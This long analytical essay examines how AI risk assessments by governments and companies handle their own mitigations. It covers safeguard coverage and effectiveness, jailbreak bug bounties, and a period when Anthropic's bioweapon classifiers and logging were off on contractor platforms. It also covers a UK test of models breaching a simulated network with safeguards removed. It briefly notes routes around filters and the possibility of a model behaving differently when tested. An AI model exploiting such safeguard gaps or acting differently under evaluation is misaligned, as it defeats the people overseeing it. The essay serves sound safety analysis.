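# Why AI risk assessments rarely evaluate their own side's mitigations

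## What a risk assessment covers, and what counts as evaluating a mitigation

In an AI risk assessment, a government or company sets out what harm artificial intelligence could cause, how likely and serious that harm is, and usually what it is doing in response. Governments use these assessments to decide what to regulate and where to spend money. AI companies use them to explain why they think a model is safe enough to release. Some critics object that the authors estimate the threat with some care but describe their own countermeasures without judging whether those will work.

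The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, has made a similar complaint about company safety policies. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025) says that most of the policies try to manage the threats that people already understand, but "none state the level of residual risk they consider acceptable".

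Whether it is fair to say that AI risk assessments rarely evaluate their own side's mitigations depends on what counts as evaluating one. A company that lists its filters gives readers some information about them, and a company that pays hackers to break its filters learns much more. But neither has yet estimated how likely its filters, monitoring and server security are, together, to keep the risk acceptably low.

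The complaint also concerns only an author's own side, meaning the government or company that writes or commissions the assessment, together with the measures it is responsible for. A ministry that works out what criminals could do with AI is producing a threat estimate, a judgement of the danger made without judging the measures against it. The ministry evaluates its own side only when it asks whether its own controls would stop those criminals. (Defence analysts call a study that weighs both sides together a net assessment.)

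### The documents

Intelligence agencies and security ministries write government threat assessments, which describe what hostile states, criminals and terrorists could do. The best-known public example is the US intelligence community's Annual Threat Assessment, which covers AI among many other subjects. A sector risk assessment covers only one part of the economy, such as electricity, banking or health care, and the agency that oversees that part usually writes it.

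A safety framework, one of the three main kinds of document that companies publish, is a company's policy on which capabilities trigger which mitigations. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, and the earliest dates from September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. All twelve companies describe mitigations for deployed models, and nine set conditions for halting a deployment. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have used these policies as a foundation for regulation, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

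A safety framework consists mostly of commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's commitment to use threat modelling and empirical testing to assess "the effectiveness and limitations of our deployment mitigations". Readers have to look for the results of that assessment in another document.

System cards, the safety documents that companies release with new models, tend to focus on what the model can do. In Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8, for example, the section on chemical and biological weapons is largely capability tests and ends with an explanation of how the results change the company's latest risk report.

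The risk report, the newest of the three, is a company's periodic statement of the risk its models pose after mitigations, and the argument for that assessment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was the first under the company's revised policy and covers all its models, including those only its staff use. The July version of that policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), commits the company to a new report every three to six months. Each must discuss how effective the mitigations are and analyse "the leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations", so at least one company has promised the evaluation that critics find missing.

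### Risk before and after mitigation

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George et al., 2025) defines a mitigation as "an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk". This definition is standard in risk analysis, but it excludes a filter that stops nothing, so every mitigation works by definition. It is better to count any measure *meant* to make a harm less likely or less severe, whether technical, organisational or legal. A safeguard is a technical mitigation applied to a model or its use, such as filtering users' requests, monitoring, or training the model to refuse. An actor's safety plan is everything it relies on for safety, now and for future models, together with its reasons for thinking this will be enough.

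Inherent risk is the risk that would exist with no mitigations in place. Much of what AI companies measure helps them estimate it. In one trial that Anthropic describes in its February report, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25%, while those who also had the company's model with its safeguards removed scored 63%. The trial measured how much help the model could give without safeguards, not how well the safeguards work.

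Residual risk is the risk that remains given how well the mitigations actually work, which may be less well than their designers hope. The term comes from safety engineering. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) says that developers of safety-critical systems document what they have done about each remaining risk, and a named "risk owner" then decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. In the paper's AI example, a developer trains a model on human feedback to refuse harmful requests, finds that some still get through, and adds another kind of training to catch them. Mitigations can also create risks. In this example, the feedback training makes the model more likely to flatter its users, which the risk owner may choose to accept.

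The gap between inherent risk and residual risk depends on a mitigation's effectiveness and coverage. Effectiveness is the share of harmful cases that the mitigation stops where it is running. Coverage is the share of relevant cases in which it is running. If a smoke alarm detects nearly every fire but is installed in only half the rooms of a house, its effectiveness is high but its coverage is poor. Companies measure effectiveness by attacking the safeguard and coverage by auditing where it is switched on.

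### Four levels of evaluation

Authors can address a mitigation at four levels of depth: listing it, matching it to a named risk, testing its effect, or judging whether the whole mitigation plan is sufficient.

Listing mitigations is the least demanding way to cover them. Saeri and colleagues collected 831 mitigations from thirteen documents by governments, standards bodies and researchers, and recorded whether each document tied its mitigations to particular risks. Four did not, including the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an expert panel's survey of the science for governments, but those four supplied only 71 of the mitigations. Yet an earlier draft of the same study, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), complains that many of the mitigations did not specify which risk they were for. Presumably some documents tied only some of their mitigations to risks.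 The researchers thought this a practical problem, since an organisation worried about misinformation needs different measures from one worried about dangerous capabilities.

Listing mitigations without evaluating them can still be reasonable. For its weaker models, Anthropic names four protections against chemical and biological misuse: a usage policy, refusal training, checks on customers who retrain a model, and channels for reporting faults. The company says it gives less detail because these models could not help an attacker much anyway, so its argument depends almost entirely on low inherent risk rather than on the protections.

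Matching means stating which danger a mitigation is for. One of the thirteen documents, the *Unified Control Framework*, pairs a control called "implement AI alignment validation system" with the risk of an AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones. Anthropic's February report has a table that does the same for four catastrophic risks. It pairs sabotage by Anthropic's own models, for example, with internal monitoring, security controls and audits for dangerous goals. The pairing exposes gaps, though it does not show that the mitigations work. For *novel* chemical and biological weapons, the table lists only "ongoing capabilities monitoring", which can detect the danger but does not prevent it. Anthropic's reason is that its best model at the time was not yet capable enough to need a preventive measure.

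Testing a mitigation produces evidence of its effectiveness. Anthropic protects its stronger models with classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block those that would help someone make a biological weapon. To test the classifiers, the company pays outside hackers up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to answer nearly any forbidden question in a field. The hackers work on eight harmful biology questions, and an automated grader checks whether the answers they extract are informative. Since May 2025, an average of more than a hundred hackers have taken part each month. Like any such test, this one covers only these questions and attackers of this skill working for this reward. It also provides no evidence about coverage, because the hackers attack a channel where the company has made sure the classifiers are on.

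Judging the whole plan also requires a stated limit on risk and a reasoned view of how likely the mitigations are to keep risk below it. The fullest public worked example is *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025). A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. This one argues that an AI assistant, given its safeguards, does not add more than a threshold amount T of expected large-scale harm.

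The developer first estimates the existing level of risk from two quantities: how long a novice without the assistant would have to work to have a given chance of causing the harm, and how long novices are willing to keep trying. The developer then repeats the estimate for novices using a version of the assistant with no safeguards, which shortens the work and so raises the risk. Next, a red team, people paid to attack the system, tries to get a set of harmful requests past the safeguards, and the developer records how much time each success takes. The developer adds that time to the novice's work, which lowers the estimated risk. Any risk still above the existing level is the risk the assistant adds, and the developer compares it with T.

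Clymer and colleagues support this calculation with a tree of claims, each of which could be false: that the red team is at least as competent as real novices, that the test requests resemble those real attackers would make, that the model does not behave differently when it is being tested, that the developer can fix a new weakness within about a month, and that the safeguards stay in place for as long as the model is available.

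The case concerns a hypothetical developer and covers only novices following one pathway to harm. For that pathway, though, the evaluation is complete. It doesn't state a percentage chance of success, but that is not a defect. Researchers at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, argue that AI risk analysts have tools for handling uncertainty other than a single guessed probability. A range or a verdict in words would do, provided the reader can tell what would count as failure.

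Anthropic comes close to meeting that standard. In February 2026 it rated the risk that its models contribute to known kinds of chemical and biological weapon as "very low but not negligible", a judgment of residual risk backed by test results. The weak point is that its limit on risk is imprecise. The company's policy calls for a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" with a model's help, but does not define "significantly".

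A more basic objection to the whole ladder comes from an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. It argues that reducing hazards one component at a time may not reduce harm, because harm arises from how the parts of a social and technical system interact. After Hurricane Katrina, for example, the authorities spent $14.5 billion on flood control, although depleted public services and other crumbling infrastructure had helped turn the flood into a catastrophe. The essay counts the safety case by Clymer and colleagues among the approaches that attribute too much of the danger to the model. The objection matters most for testing, because an author can collect excellent results for every filter and still not know whether fewer people will be harmed. It is also a reason to keep judgement of the whole plan separate from test results, however many there are.

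### Working out what remains

A mitigation stops a harmful case only if it is running on that case and also catches it. The share it stops is therefore coverage multiplied by effectiveness, and what remains is:

residual risk = inherent risk × (1 − coverage × effectiveness)

Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI service would lead to 100 harms a year without any mitigation. A filter that runs on all traffic and stops 95% of the harmful cases it checks would leave 5 harms. If the same filter ran on only 95% of traffic, it would stop 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, and leave 9.75 harms, so a small gap in coverage would nearly double the harm.

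| Coverage | Effectiveness | Harms left out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 5 |
| 95% | 95% | 9.75 |
| 95% | 99% | 5.95 |
| 95% | 100% | 5 |
| 80% | 95% | 24 |

With coverage at 95%, even a perfect filter leaves 5 harms, so a company that improves its filter without checking where it runs can't get below that number. Coverage should be measured as the share of *harmful* cases on which the filter runs, which can be lower than the share of all traffic because attackers look for routes without a filter. If a fifth of them find the unprotected 5% of traffic, as in the last row, real coverage is 80% and 24 harms remain.

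Anthropic deliberately leaves some gaps in coverage by exempting certain vetted customers from its classifiers, because their legitimate work needs the blocked material. In February, one life sciences company could use up to 10,000 such exemptions. Other gaps are accidental. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company disclosed in its August risk report that the classifiers had not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate the answers, from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging.

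Anthropic later had a model search the conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Nearly all came from the company's own teams or from deliberate attack exercises. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company still retroactively raised its February rating from "very low" to "low", writing that the discovery made other, similar gaps more likely. The count of 133 million is not enough to calculate a coverage rate, which also depends on total traffic and on how many would-be attackers could have found this route. Anthropic conceded that a would-be attacker could probably have got hired by a vendor.

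No bug bounty would have revealed the fault. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that if someone claimed to have beaten the classifiers, there would be a good chance that they had bypassed them rather than found a jailbreak that got through them.

Companies rarely rely on one filter, and with two or more, the remaining risk also depends on how often they fail together. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two safeguards each miss 10% of harmful cases. If their failures are independent, 1% of harmful cases get past both. If every case that gets past one also gets past the other, the figure is 10%, and the second safeguard adds nothing. Testing each safeguard separately would give the same results in both situations. Anthropic's stray setting is a small example of failures that coincide, since it disabled both the barrier and the record that would have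 shown the barrier was down.

An assessor can deal with this by attacking the layers together. Clymer and colleagues do so for most of their safeguards. For convenience, they test account bans separately and add to the main result the time an attacker would lose to a ban. The alternative is to model the dependence, which is difficult. The models behind *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post about estimating AI harms in numbers, treat all parameters as independent, as its authors acknowledge in a discussion of the post. They could relax the assumption, but experts would then have to estimate more parameters, perhaps badly.

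The formula also depends on what counts as a case. If a filter stops 95% of single requests and each try is independent, a person who tries twenty times has about a 64% chance of getting through at least once. Whether that matters depends on the threat. Anthropic expects that a non-expert building a biological weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so one answer that gets past the safeguards would help only a little. It acknowledges that it could be wrong, and that it is less confident in its safeguards if short exchanges are enough.

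### A test with the safeguards on, and the word "sufficient"

Some published statements look like evaluations of a mitigation, but it is hard to tell whether they count as one. Suppose a company asks a model 100 dangerous questions with its safeguards on, and the model answers 3. The safeguards may be excellent, or the model may not know the other 97 answers. Finding out requires a second run with the safeguards off. If the same model then answers 60 questions, the safeguards stopped 57 of those 60 answers, an effectiveness of 95%, but if it still answers only 3, they had no effect.

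The single run is therefore only matching, however precise its result. It roughly measures the danger that remains when people ask directly, but it cannot show that any of the safety comes from the safeguards. Adding the second run makes it a test, though only against people who do not try to get round the safeguards. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, therefore calls for companies to publish results from before and after mitigation and to include attacks. The confusion between refusal and ignorance can start in the policy itself. In the passages that METR collected, Microsoft rates a model as low risk for weapons of mass destruction if it either does not respond to such queries or responds with information that is already public, so a model that refuses gets the same rating as one that lacks the knowledge.

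The other doubtful case is a bare statement that safeguards are "sufficient". Although it is worded as a judgement on the whole plan, without evidence it belongs near the bottom of the ladder. It counts as matching if the author names the threat and as listing if not. Anthropic writes that its protection of model weights, the files that contain a trained model, is "sufficient security that it would be difficult for most attackers" to steal them, and it excludes sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers from that claim. This is careful matching, because readers learn which attackers the company has in mind and which it does not expect to stop. To count as a test, the statement would need evidence such as the record of a simulated break-in.

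In METR's extracts, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a highly capable model. This is a condition for a future decision rather than a finding, and it does not state how much risk would be acceptable. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* argues that nobody can assess whether mitigations reduce harm to an acceptable level without first quantifying the harm. That may ask too much, since a limit stated in words can also be clear enough to show when a safeguard fails to meet it. But if an author calls a safeguard sufficient without stating any limit, outsiders cannot show that the claim is wrong.

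## What government assessments say about the government's own measures

A government can test whether companies' safeguards work and whether its own laws, reviews and defences do. People call both of these evaluating mitigations, but only the second evaluates the government's own side. A government could have an excellent laboratory for breaking through chatbots' filters and still never check whether its AI policy makes anyone safer.

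### Seventeen sector risk assessments

The most systematic public check on government AI risk assessments concerns a US programme that has since lost its legal basis. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required the agencies that oversee critical infrastructure, such as water, electricity and food production, to assess the risks of AI in their sectors within 90 days and then every year. Nine agencies, including the Treasury and the Environmental Protection Agency, sent the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) 17 assessments, covering 16 sectors and one subsector.

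The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined all 17 assessments in *Artificial Intelligence* (December 2024). GAO checked each one for six activities that it had drawn from federal guidance on risk. It counted an activity as partly done if the assessment covered at least one element of it.

| Activity | Assessments that did it fully | The others |
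|---|---|---|
| Documenting the method | 15 | 2 partly |
| Identifying uses of AI in the sector | 17 | None |
| Identifying potential risks | 0 | 16 partly, 1 not at all |
| Evaluating the level of risk | 0 | None measured both likelihood and impact |
| Identifying mitigations | 16 | 1 not at all |
| Matching mitigations to risks | 0 | 7 partly, 10 not at all |

Nearly every agency could list mitigations, but few could explain which risk each one addressed. The mitigations included testing and validating AI systems, keeping backup systems, tracking where a model's data comes from, and installing kill switches in case an attacker compromises an AI. One agency described the risks of using AI to configure and run networks and wrote that multiple strategies existed to keep networks reliable, but did not name any. Another had mitigations for attacks that use AI but did not connect them to the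 specific attacks it had described.

The last two of the six activities in GAO's standard correspond to listing and matching. None of the six required an agency to find out whether mitigations such as kill switches work, or to re-estimate the risk with them in place.

The agencies described what their sectors used AI for and what could go wrong, but only one of the 17 assessments estimated how likely any harm was, and the agencies didn't measure how well the protections worked. The audit therefore doesn't quite fit the usual complaint that governments study the threat carefully and neglect the response.

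It is also unclear how many of these mitigations were the government's own. In April 2024, DHS used the assessments to write safety guidelines for infrastructure owners and operators. When an agency advises a power company to install a backup system, the company is the one that would do the work. The agency still has its own measures to evaluate, including the advice itself, but GAO's six activities did not cover those. GAO did not say which agencies or sectors did better or worse, because the assessments might contain sensitive information.

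The agencies told GAO that the gaps arose because 90 days was too short, uses of AI were changing quickly, and they had little data on uses or risks in their sectors. Incomplete guidance was probably a bigger cause. Most agencies said they had followed the template that DHS gave them in late 2023. That template left out the likelihood of a harm, the level of risk, and the link between mitigations and risks, and the assessments did worst on these points.

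GAO suggests the links were also missing because the agencies had not yet worked out the level of risk. This can only be part of the answer, since an agency can match a backup generator to power cuts without knowing how often the power fails. It seems more likely that agencies didn't match measures to risks because nobody had asked them to. The audit does not explain why DHS had not asked.

### What became of the recommendation

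DHS had already begun to fix its template in August 2024, when it asked agencies to connect mitigations to specific uses of AI and to rate risks with percentages or rankings. The new version still did not fully cover likelihood, and neither did a separate framework that DHS issued that November. GAO recommended that DHS close the remaining gaps quickly and share the new guidance with all nine agencies. DHS agreed. It expected a second round of assessments by the end of January 2025 and promised the guidance by 31 March.

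President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, ending its requirement for annual AI assessments days before the second round was due, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. A 2021 law still requires the agencies to assess risks to their sectors, but it does not specifically require them to assess AI.

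GAO still lists its recommendation as open. DHS told GAO that the government had paused work under a 2024 presidential memorandum on infrastructure security while it reviewed its preparedness policy. Officials did not expect final guidance from that review until June 2026, and said agencies would then need more time to act on it. As of February 2026, DHS expected to carry out GAO's recommendation by 31 March 2027, two years later than it first promised. GAO's update does not mention a second round of assessments.

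### The 2026 Annual Threat Assessment

US intelligence agencies, by contrast, must by law report each year on "worldwide threats to the national security of the U.S." In its March report, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) says it concentrates on "the most direct, serious threats", mainly those of the coming year. This remit does not require the agencies to assess whether American countermeasures work.

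The passage on AI is little more than a page long, and most of it is about competition. The agencies write that China aims to displace the United States as the world leader in AI by 2030, and they explain why countries want to make advanced chips at home. They comment only briefly on safety, writing that new technologies bring risks that "require serious analysis and mitigation from the outset", that humans must keep control of the machines, and that military and intelligence uses of AI need "careful human engineering" to reduce the risk of AI autonomy before wide deployment.

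The passage names no US law, test, export rule or safeguard, so it doesn't even list the government's measures. It comes closest to matching a risk with a mitigation when it pairs AI autonomy with careful engineering, but that is a hope about how people will build systems, not a measure anyone has taken. The passage is also weak as a threat estimate, because it gives no likelihood for any harm from AI. The report's separate chapter on cyberattacks doesn't mention AI.

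The same agencies do judge US policy on other subjects. They credit "tougher U.S. policies and regional enforcement" with a sharp fall in encounters with migrants at the Mexican border, which were 83.8% lower in January 2026 than a year before. They also write that border measures and deportations have reduced terrorists' access to the country, and that the nuclear deterrent "continues to ensure our safety here at home".

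The border figures are before-and-after comparisons, so they are closer to testing than anything in the AI passage, but some are weak tests. The agencies report that the weight of fentanyl seized at the Mexican border fell by 56% after President Trump took office. They attribute this to pressure from both governments and to fighting inside the cartels. However, seizures also fall when officers catch less of what crosses. The report also cites a fall of nearly 30% in deaths from synthetic opioids. This is better evidence that less fentanyl was reaching users, but the twelve months it covers began in September 2024, before the policy changed.

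Intelligence analysts traditionally leave their own government's policy out of their estimates. This custom can't fully explain why the AI passage doesn't assess the government's measures, because the border chapter does judge current policy, nearly always favourably. The difference may also be due to data, since border agencies count encounters and seizures every month, while nobody has a comparable count of the harms that AI policy prevents. Favourable judgements may also be easier to publish.

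The agencies project that the number of missiles threatening the United States will grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. They write that Russia and China are developing nuclear systems meant to get past American missile defences, but they do not estimate how many missiles those defences would stop.

A passage on Taiwan comes closer to weighing an attack against the defence. If the United States intervened in a war there, the agencies expect Chinese cyberattacks would probably cause "significant but recoverable disruptions" to American transport. "Recoverable" is a judgement of residual risk, because it depends on how well American operators could repair the damage. The agencies could have made a similar judgement about AI without endorsing or criticising any particular policy.

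### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It sets up a new government assessment of AI models, so its wording strongly influences what officials will measure.

The order requires several departments to develop a classified process for testing what AI models can do in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The departments must also design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as infrastructure companies. The public release may come later still. The order states that this section does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

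The order does not require officials to test developers' safeguards. The benchmark measures capability, and the order does not specify whether officials should run it with a model's safeguards on or off, or whether they should try to bypass them. The order mentions cybersecurity, confidentiality and insider-risk requirements, but these protect the developer's model while the government has access to it.

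Officials could still use the 30 days to attack safeguards. The Congressional Research Service describes the review as time for agencies to probe models for offensive and defensive uses, and says participating companies may face more questions about their red-teaming results.

The order also aims to strengthen the government's own defences, without assessing how good they are. It directs the military and the bodies responsible for national security systems to prioritise cyber defence. It also calls for binding directives to civilian agencies, wider access to defensive AI tools for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, and more hiring of security specialists.

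The closest thing to an evaluation is a new clearinghouse, where government and industry will look for software flaws, confirm them and coordinate the patches. Each flaw they find comes from testing one piece of software, so it does not show what share of attacks a government network would survive. No clause requires anyone to report whether the defences are good enough.

An executive order is an instruction, so it would be unfair to fault it for not containing an assessment, which may come in later documents. The main document that followed this order, a voluntary framework, is secret. The administration finalised it in August and had still not released it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It remained unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which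 models it covered.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a developer that knew the test questions could train a model to do well or badly on them. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* accepts that some technical detail should stay classified, and suggests keeping the red-teaming benchmarks secret while publishing the rule for which models are covered. A draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would go further and add independent audits.

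Meanwhile, officials have been making decisions that seem to depend on some view of safeguards. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which Conner also wrote for the Center for American Progress, describes several. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them out of public use. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. In July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release.

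The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, objects mainly to the concentration of power in the president's hands. Without published reasons, outsiders also can't tell whether the government has evaluated a mitigation. Officials may have cleared GPT-5.6 because its safeguards held up, because its capabilities worried them less than they had expected, or for unrelated reasons.

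### Judging the voluntary review as a mitigation

A government review of new models is itself a mitigation, so it can be judged on its coverage and effectiveness. The Congressional Research Service identifies gaps that fit these two terms, though it doesn't use them. The review covers fewer models if major developers decline to take part or officials define covered models too narrowly, and it is less effective if it is too short to find a model's risks.

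Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers submit four out of five of the models that matter, and that a 30-day review finds half the serious weaknesses in each. If the weaknesses are spread evenly among the models, the reviews catch 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, of them. Longer reviews that found every weakness in the submitted models would raise the figure only to 80%, because developers would still not submit a fifth of the models. A government that wanted to evaluate its own policy could start by publishing how many developers take part and how many serious weaknesses the reviews have found, which would not reveal any test questions.

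The briefing also raises a doubt about the clearinghouse's funding. The order relies on existing budgets, and the Treasury, which leads the work, did not specifically request money for it for financial year 2027. A measure without the staff to run it may have very little coverage.

The briefing and GAO's audit both come from bodies that work for Congress and do not run the programmes they examine. US agencies' measures against AI risk have therefore had some public scrutiny, but in these two cases it came from another branch of government. Neither document assesses whether the measures are enough. GAO checked whether the assessments were complete, and the Congressional Research Service lists ways the order could fall short without estimating how likely each one is.

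### A threat measured with the safeguards off

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) that the two OpenAI models compromised Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network, without human help in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer of the two models, succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. The institute's chief executive wrote that staff had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

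The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and states that the results do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards on, as in public use. No security team was watching the simulated network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. The results therefore help to estimate inherent risk, but they do not show how many of these attacks OpenAI's safeguards would have blocked or a competent security team would have stopped.

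Constantin adds that the institute found its results consistent with OpenAI's view that both models meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. This is valuable outside confirmation, but only of the part of OpenAI's assessment that deals with the threat. The company's claim that it can release such models safely also depends on safeguards that this test left out.

Testing a model without its safeguards is useful because attackers may find a way round them, and because a comparable model may later appear with open weights, which anyone can download and strip of its safeguards. The AI Security Institute found in 2025 that open models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models. It has since measured smaller gaps, but cautions that these cannot be used to predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in cyber capability. If they do, results from tests without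 safeguards give early warning of what people will be able to do with open models once the safeguards are removed.

The test provides some evidence about defences, though not about OpenAI's. According to Constantin, Zero Energy follows many of the recommended practices for protecting a network, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's adviser on cyber defence, reviewed its design. The models still got in every time. This suggests that good preventive controls alone are not enough to stop these models, although the setup error weakens the evidence.

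The lack of defenders matters as much, because real organisations also rely on detecting intruders. Earlier in the year, the AI Security Institute acknowledged that its simulated networks had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Repeating the Zero Energy runs with a security team on duty, and again with OpenAI's safeguards switched on, would show how much each contributes.

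### Where governments do evaluate mitigations

The same institute assessed safeguards in another evaluation, of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, published earlier in 2026. That evaluation also used benchmark tasks and simulated networks, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and the institute ranked the model among the strongest it had tested on cyber tasks. Estimating residual risk requires testing both a model's capabilities and its safeguards.

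Governments do test some mitigations. But when the institute tests the safeguards on GPT-5.5, the British government is checking the work of OpenAI, which designed those safeguards and is responsible for them. An excellent report on them can still leave open whether the government's own measures are effective.

The *International AI Safety Report* is even further from being a government's assessment of itself, because its expert panel writes for many governments. The 2026 edition, as the Center for American Progress quotes it, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into misuse, malfunctions and effects on society. Such a panel's evidence about safeguards can help a minister choose a policy, but judging safeguards in general is different from judging whether one country's rules, inspectors and budgets have reduced its risk.

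The clearest case of a government body testing its own measures is much smaller. Over two weeks, engineers at the AI Security Institute used several advanced models to search for configuration mistakes in their own cloud computing platform. They worked on a staging version, a copy for testing changes before they go live, and found and fixed several real problems. The institute mentions that the UK Government Cyber Coordination Centre has published a similar case study.

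This exercise reaches the level of testing, and the institute publicly admitted that its defences had faults. But the number of faults found does not show how many remain, and one research platform is not representative of a government's networks. The exercise also tested a technical defence rather than a policy.

To judge its model-testing programme as a mitigation, the British government would have to ask how often companies fix the weaknesses that the AI Security Institute finds, and which models the institute never tests. The Zero Energy results covered only OpenAI's models, and the institute expects to test other companies' models.

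## Why intelligence analysts leave their own government's policy out of their estimates

A role boundary is a rule or custom that keeps the people who estimate a threat from judging their own side's response to it. US intelligence agencies have followed one, with exceptions, since the early Cold War. Their analysts describe what foreign governments can do and are likely to do, and officials elsewhere decide how the United States should respond. If the boundary is sound, analysts may be acting properly when they leave American AI safeguards out of a threat report.

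Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who ran the Office of National Estimates at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) from 1952 to 1967, did much to establish this custom. His office drafted National Intelligence Estimates, the intelligence agencies' joint views on questions such as how large the Soviet bomber force would become.

### Kent's case for separation

During the Second World War Kent helped lead a government research unit staffed by scholars. In 1945 the unit moved to the State Department, which scattered the unit's staff among regional offices, where they worked for the officials in charge of policy. Kent resigned in 1946 and wrote *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy*, published in 1949. In *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949*, Jack Davis, who had served under Kent at the CIA, calls it probably the most influential book ever written on American intelligence analysis.

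Kent thought good management could solve most of the problems that arise when analysts work for policymakers, such as bosses who waste their time on trivial questions. But he saw no way to stop analysts from shading their findings to suit what their bosses wished or feared. He therefore wanted to keep analysts in a separate organisation, while pushing them to ask policymakers what they needed to know. In his view, the analysts' job was to stand behind policymakers "with the book open at the right page".

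This rule was looser than the custom that grew out of it. Kent did not want analysts to set objectives or draft policy, but he thought they could "analyze alternative courses without indicating choice" if policymakers asked. He conceded that it was more dangerous for analysts to be too far from policy than too close. Later in his career he became stricter, and warned a colleague that analysts who went "downtown" to mix with policymakers would begin "to serve power rather than truth".

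After he retired, Kent returned to the subject in a long essay, "The Law and Custom of the National Intelligence Estimate", which appears in the CIA-published collection *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* (Kent, 1994). It describes how the armed services' plans for their own forces influenced their estimates of Soviet forces. The US Air Force wanted a large fleet of B-52 bombers, and Kent found it hard to separate that wish from its judgements about the number of Soviet bombers. The Army wanted its ground troops at full strength, and its intelligence officers objected to any forecast that a conventional war in Europe would soon turn nuclear, because nuclear war was mainly the Air Force's responsibility. Kent wrote that to accept such a forecast would be virtually to "estimate the US Army out of business".

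The essay also quotes the National Security Act of 1947, which gave the CIA the duty to "correlate and evaluate intelligence relating to the national security". Those words do not forbid judging American policy, so the boundary seems to rest more on custom than on statute. Kent took it for granted, writing in a 1968 essay that an estimate is "wholly—and properly—mute" about the domestic considerations that sometimes settle foreign policy.

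### Kendall's objection

Willmoore Kendall, a political philosopher who had briefly headed the Latin American branch of what became the CIA, reviewed Kent's book in 1949. He complained that Kent's analysts had to stop their research at "the 3-mile limit", the edge of American territorial waters, even when the question they were studying extended past it. Their reports would therefore consider only the American policy in force, because the alternatives counted as domestic matters.

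Kendall traced this omission to a mistaken idea of forecasting. He thought analysts treated the future as a tape already printed inside a machine and saw their job as reading it to the planners. He wanted contingent predictions instead. For example, he thought it would be more useful to list the factors that would decide whether Charles de Gaulle took power in France, and to explain how outsiders could influence them, than to announce that de Gaulle would take power in six months.

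Whether Kent's analysts can safely ignore American policy depends on how much it affects the foreign events they are forecasting. They lose nothing by ignoring it if it has very little effect. But Kendall was right that when the effect is large, analysts who leave the policy out are assuming, without saying so, that it will stay as it is. His remedy is only a step towards evaluating a policy, though, because an analyst can list everything the United States could influence without judging whether its present efforts are working.

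Davis found too little evidence to conclude that Kent and Kendall ever debated the matter, and he believes that Kendall was far outside the mainstream in 1949. Kent apparently ignored Kendall's review in his later writing.

### The boundary in practice

How strictly the CIA kept to the boundary depended partly on who was in power. Kent's approach suited the 1950s, when President Eisenhower held regular meetings of the National Security Council and the briefing books regularly included intelligence estimates. President Kennedy worked less formally, President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger were hostile to the CIA's analysis, and analysts grew used to working without guidance.

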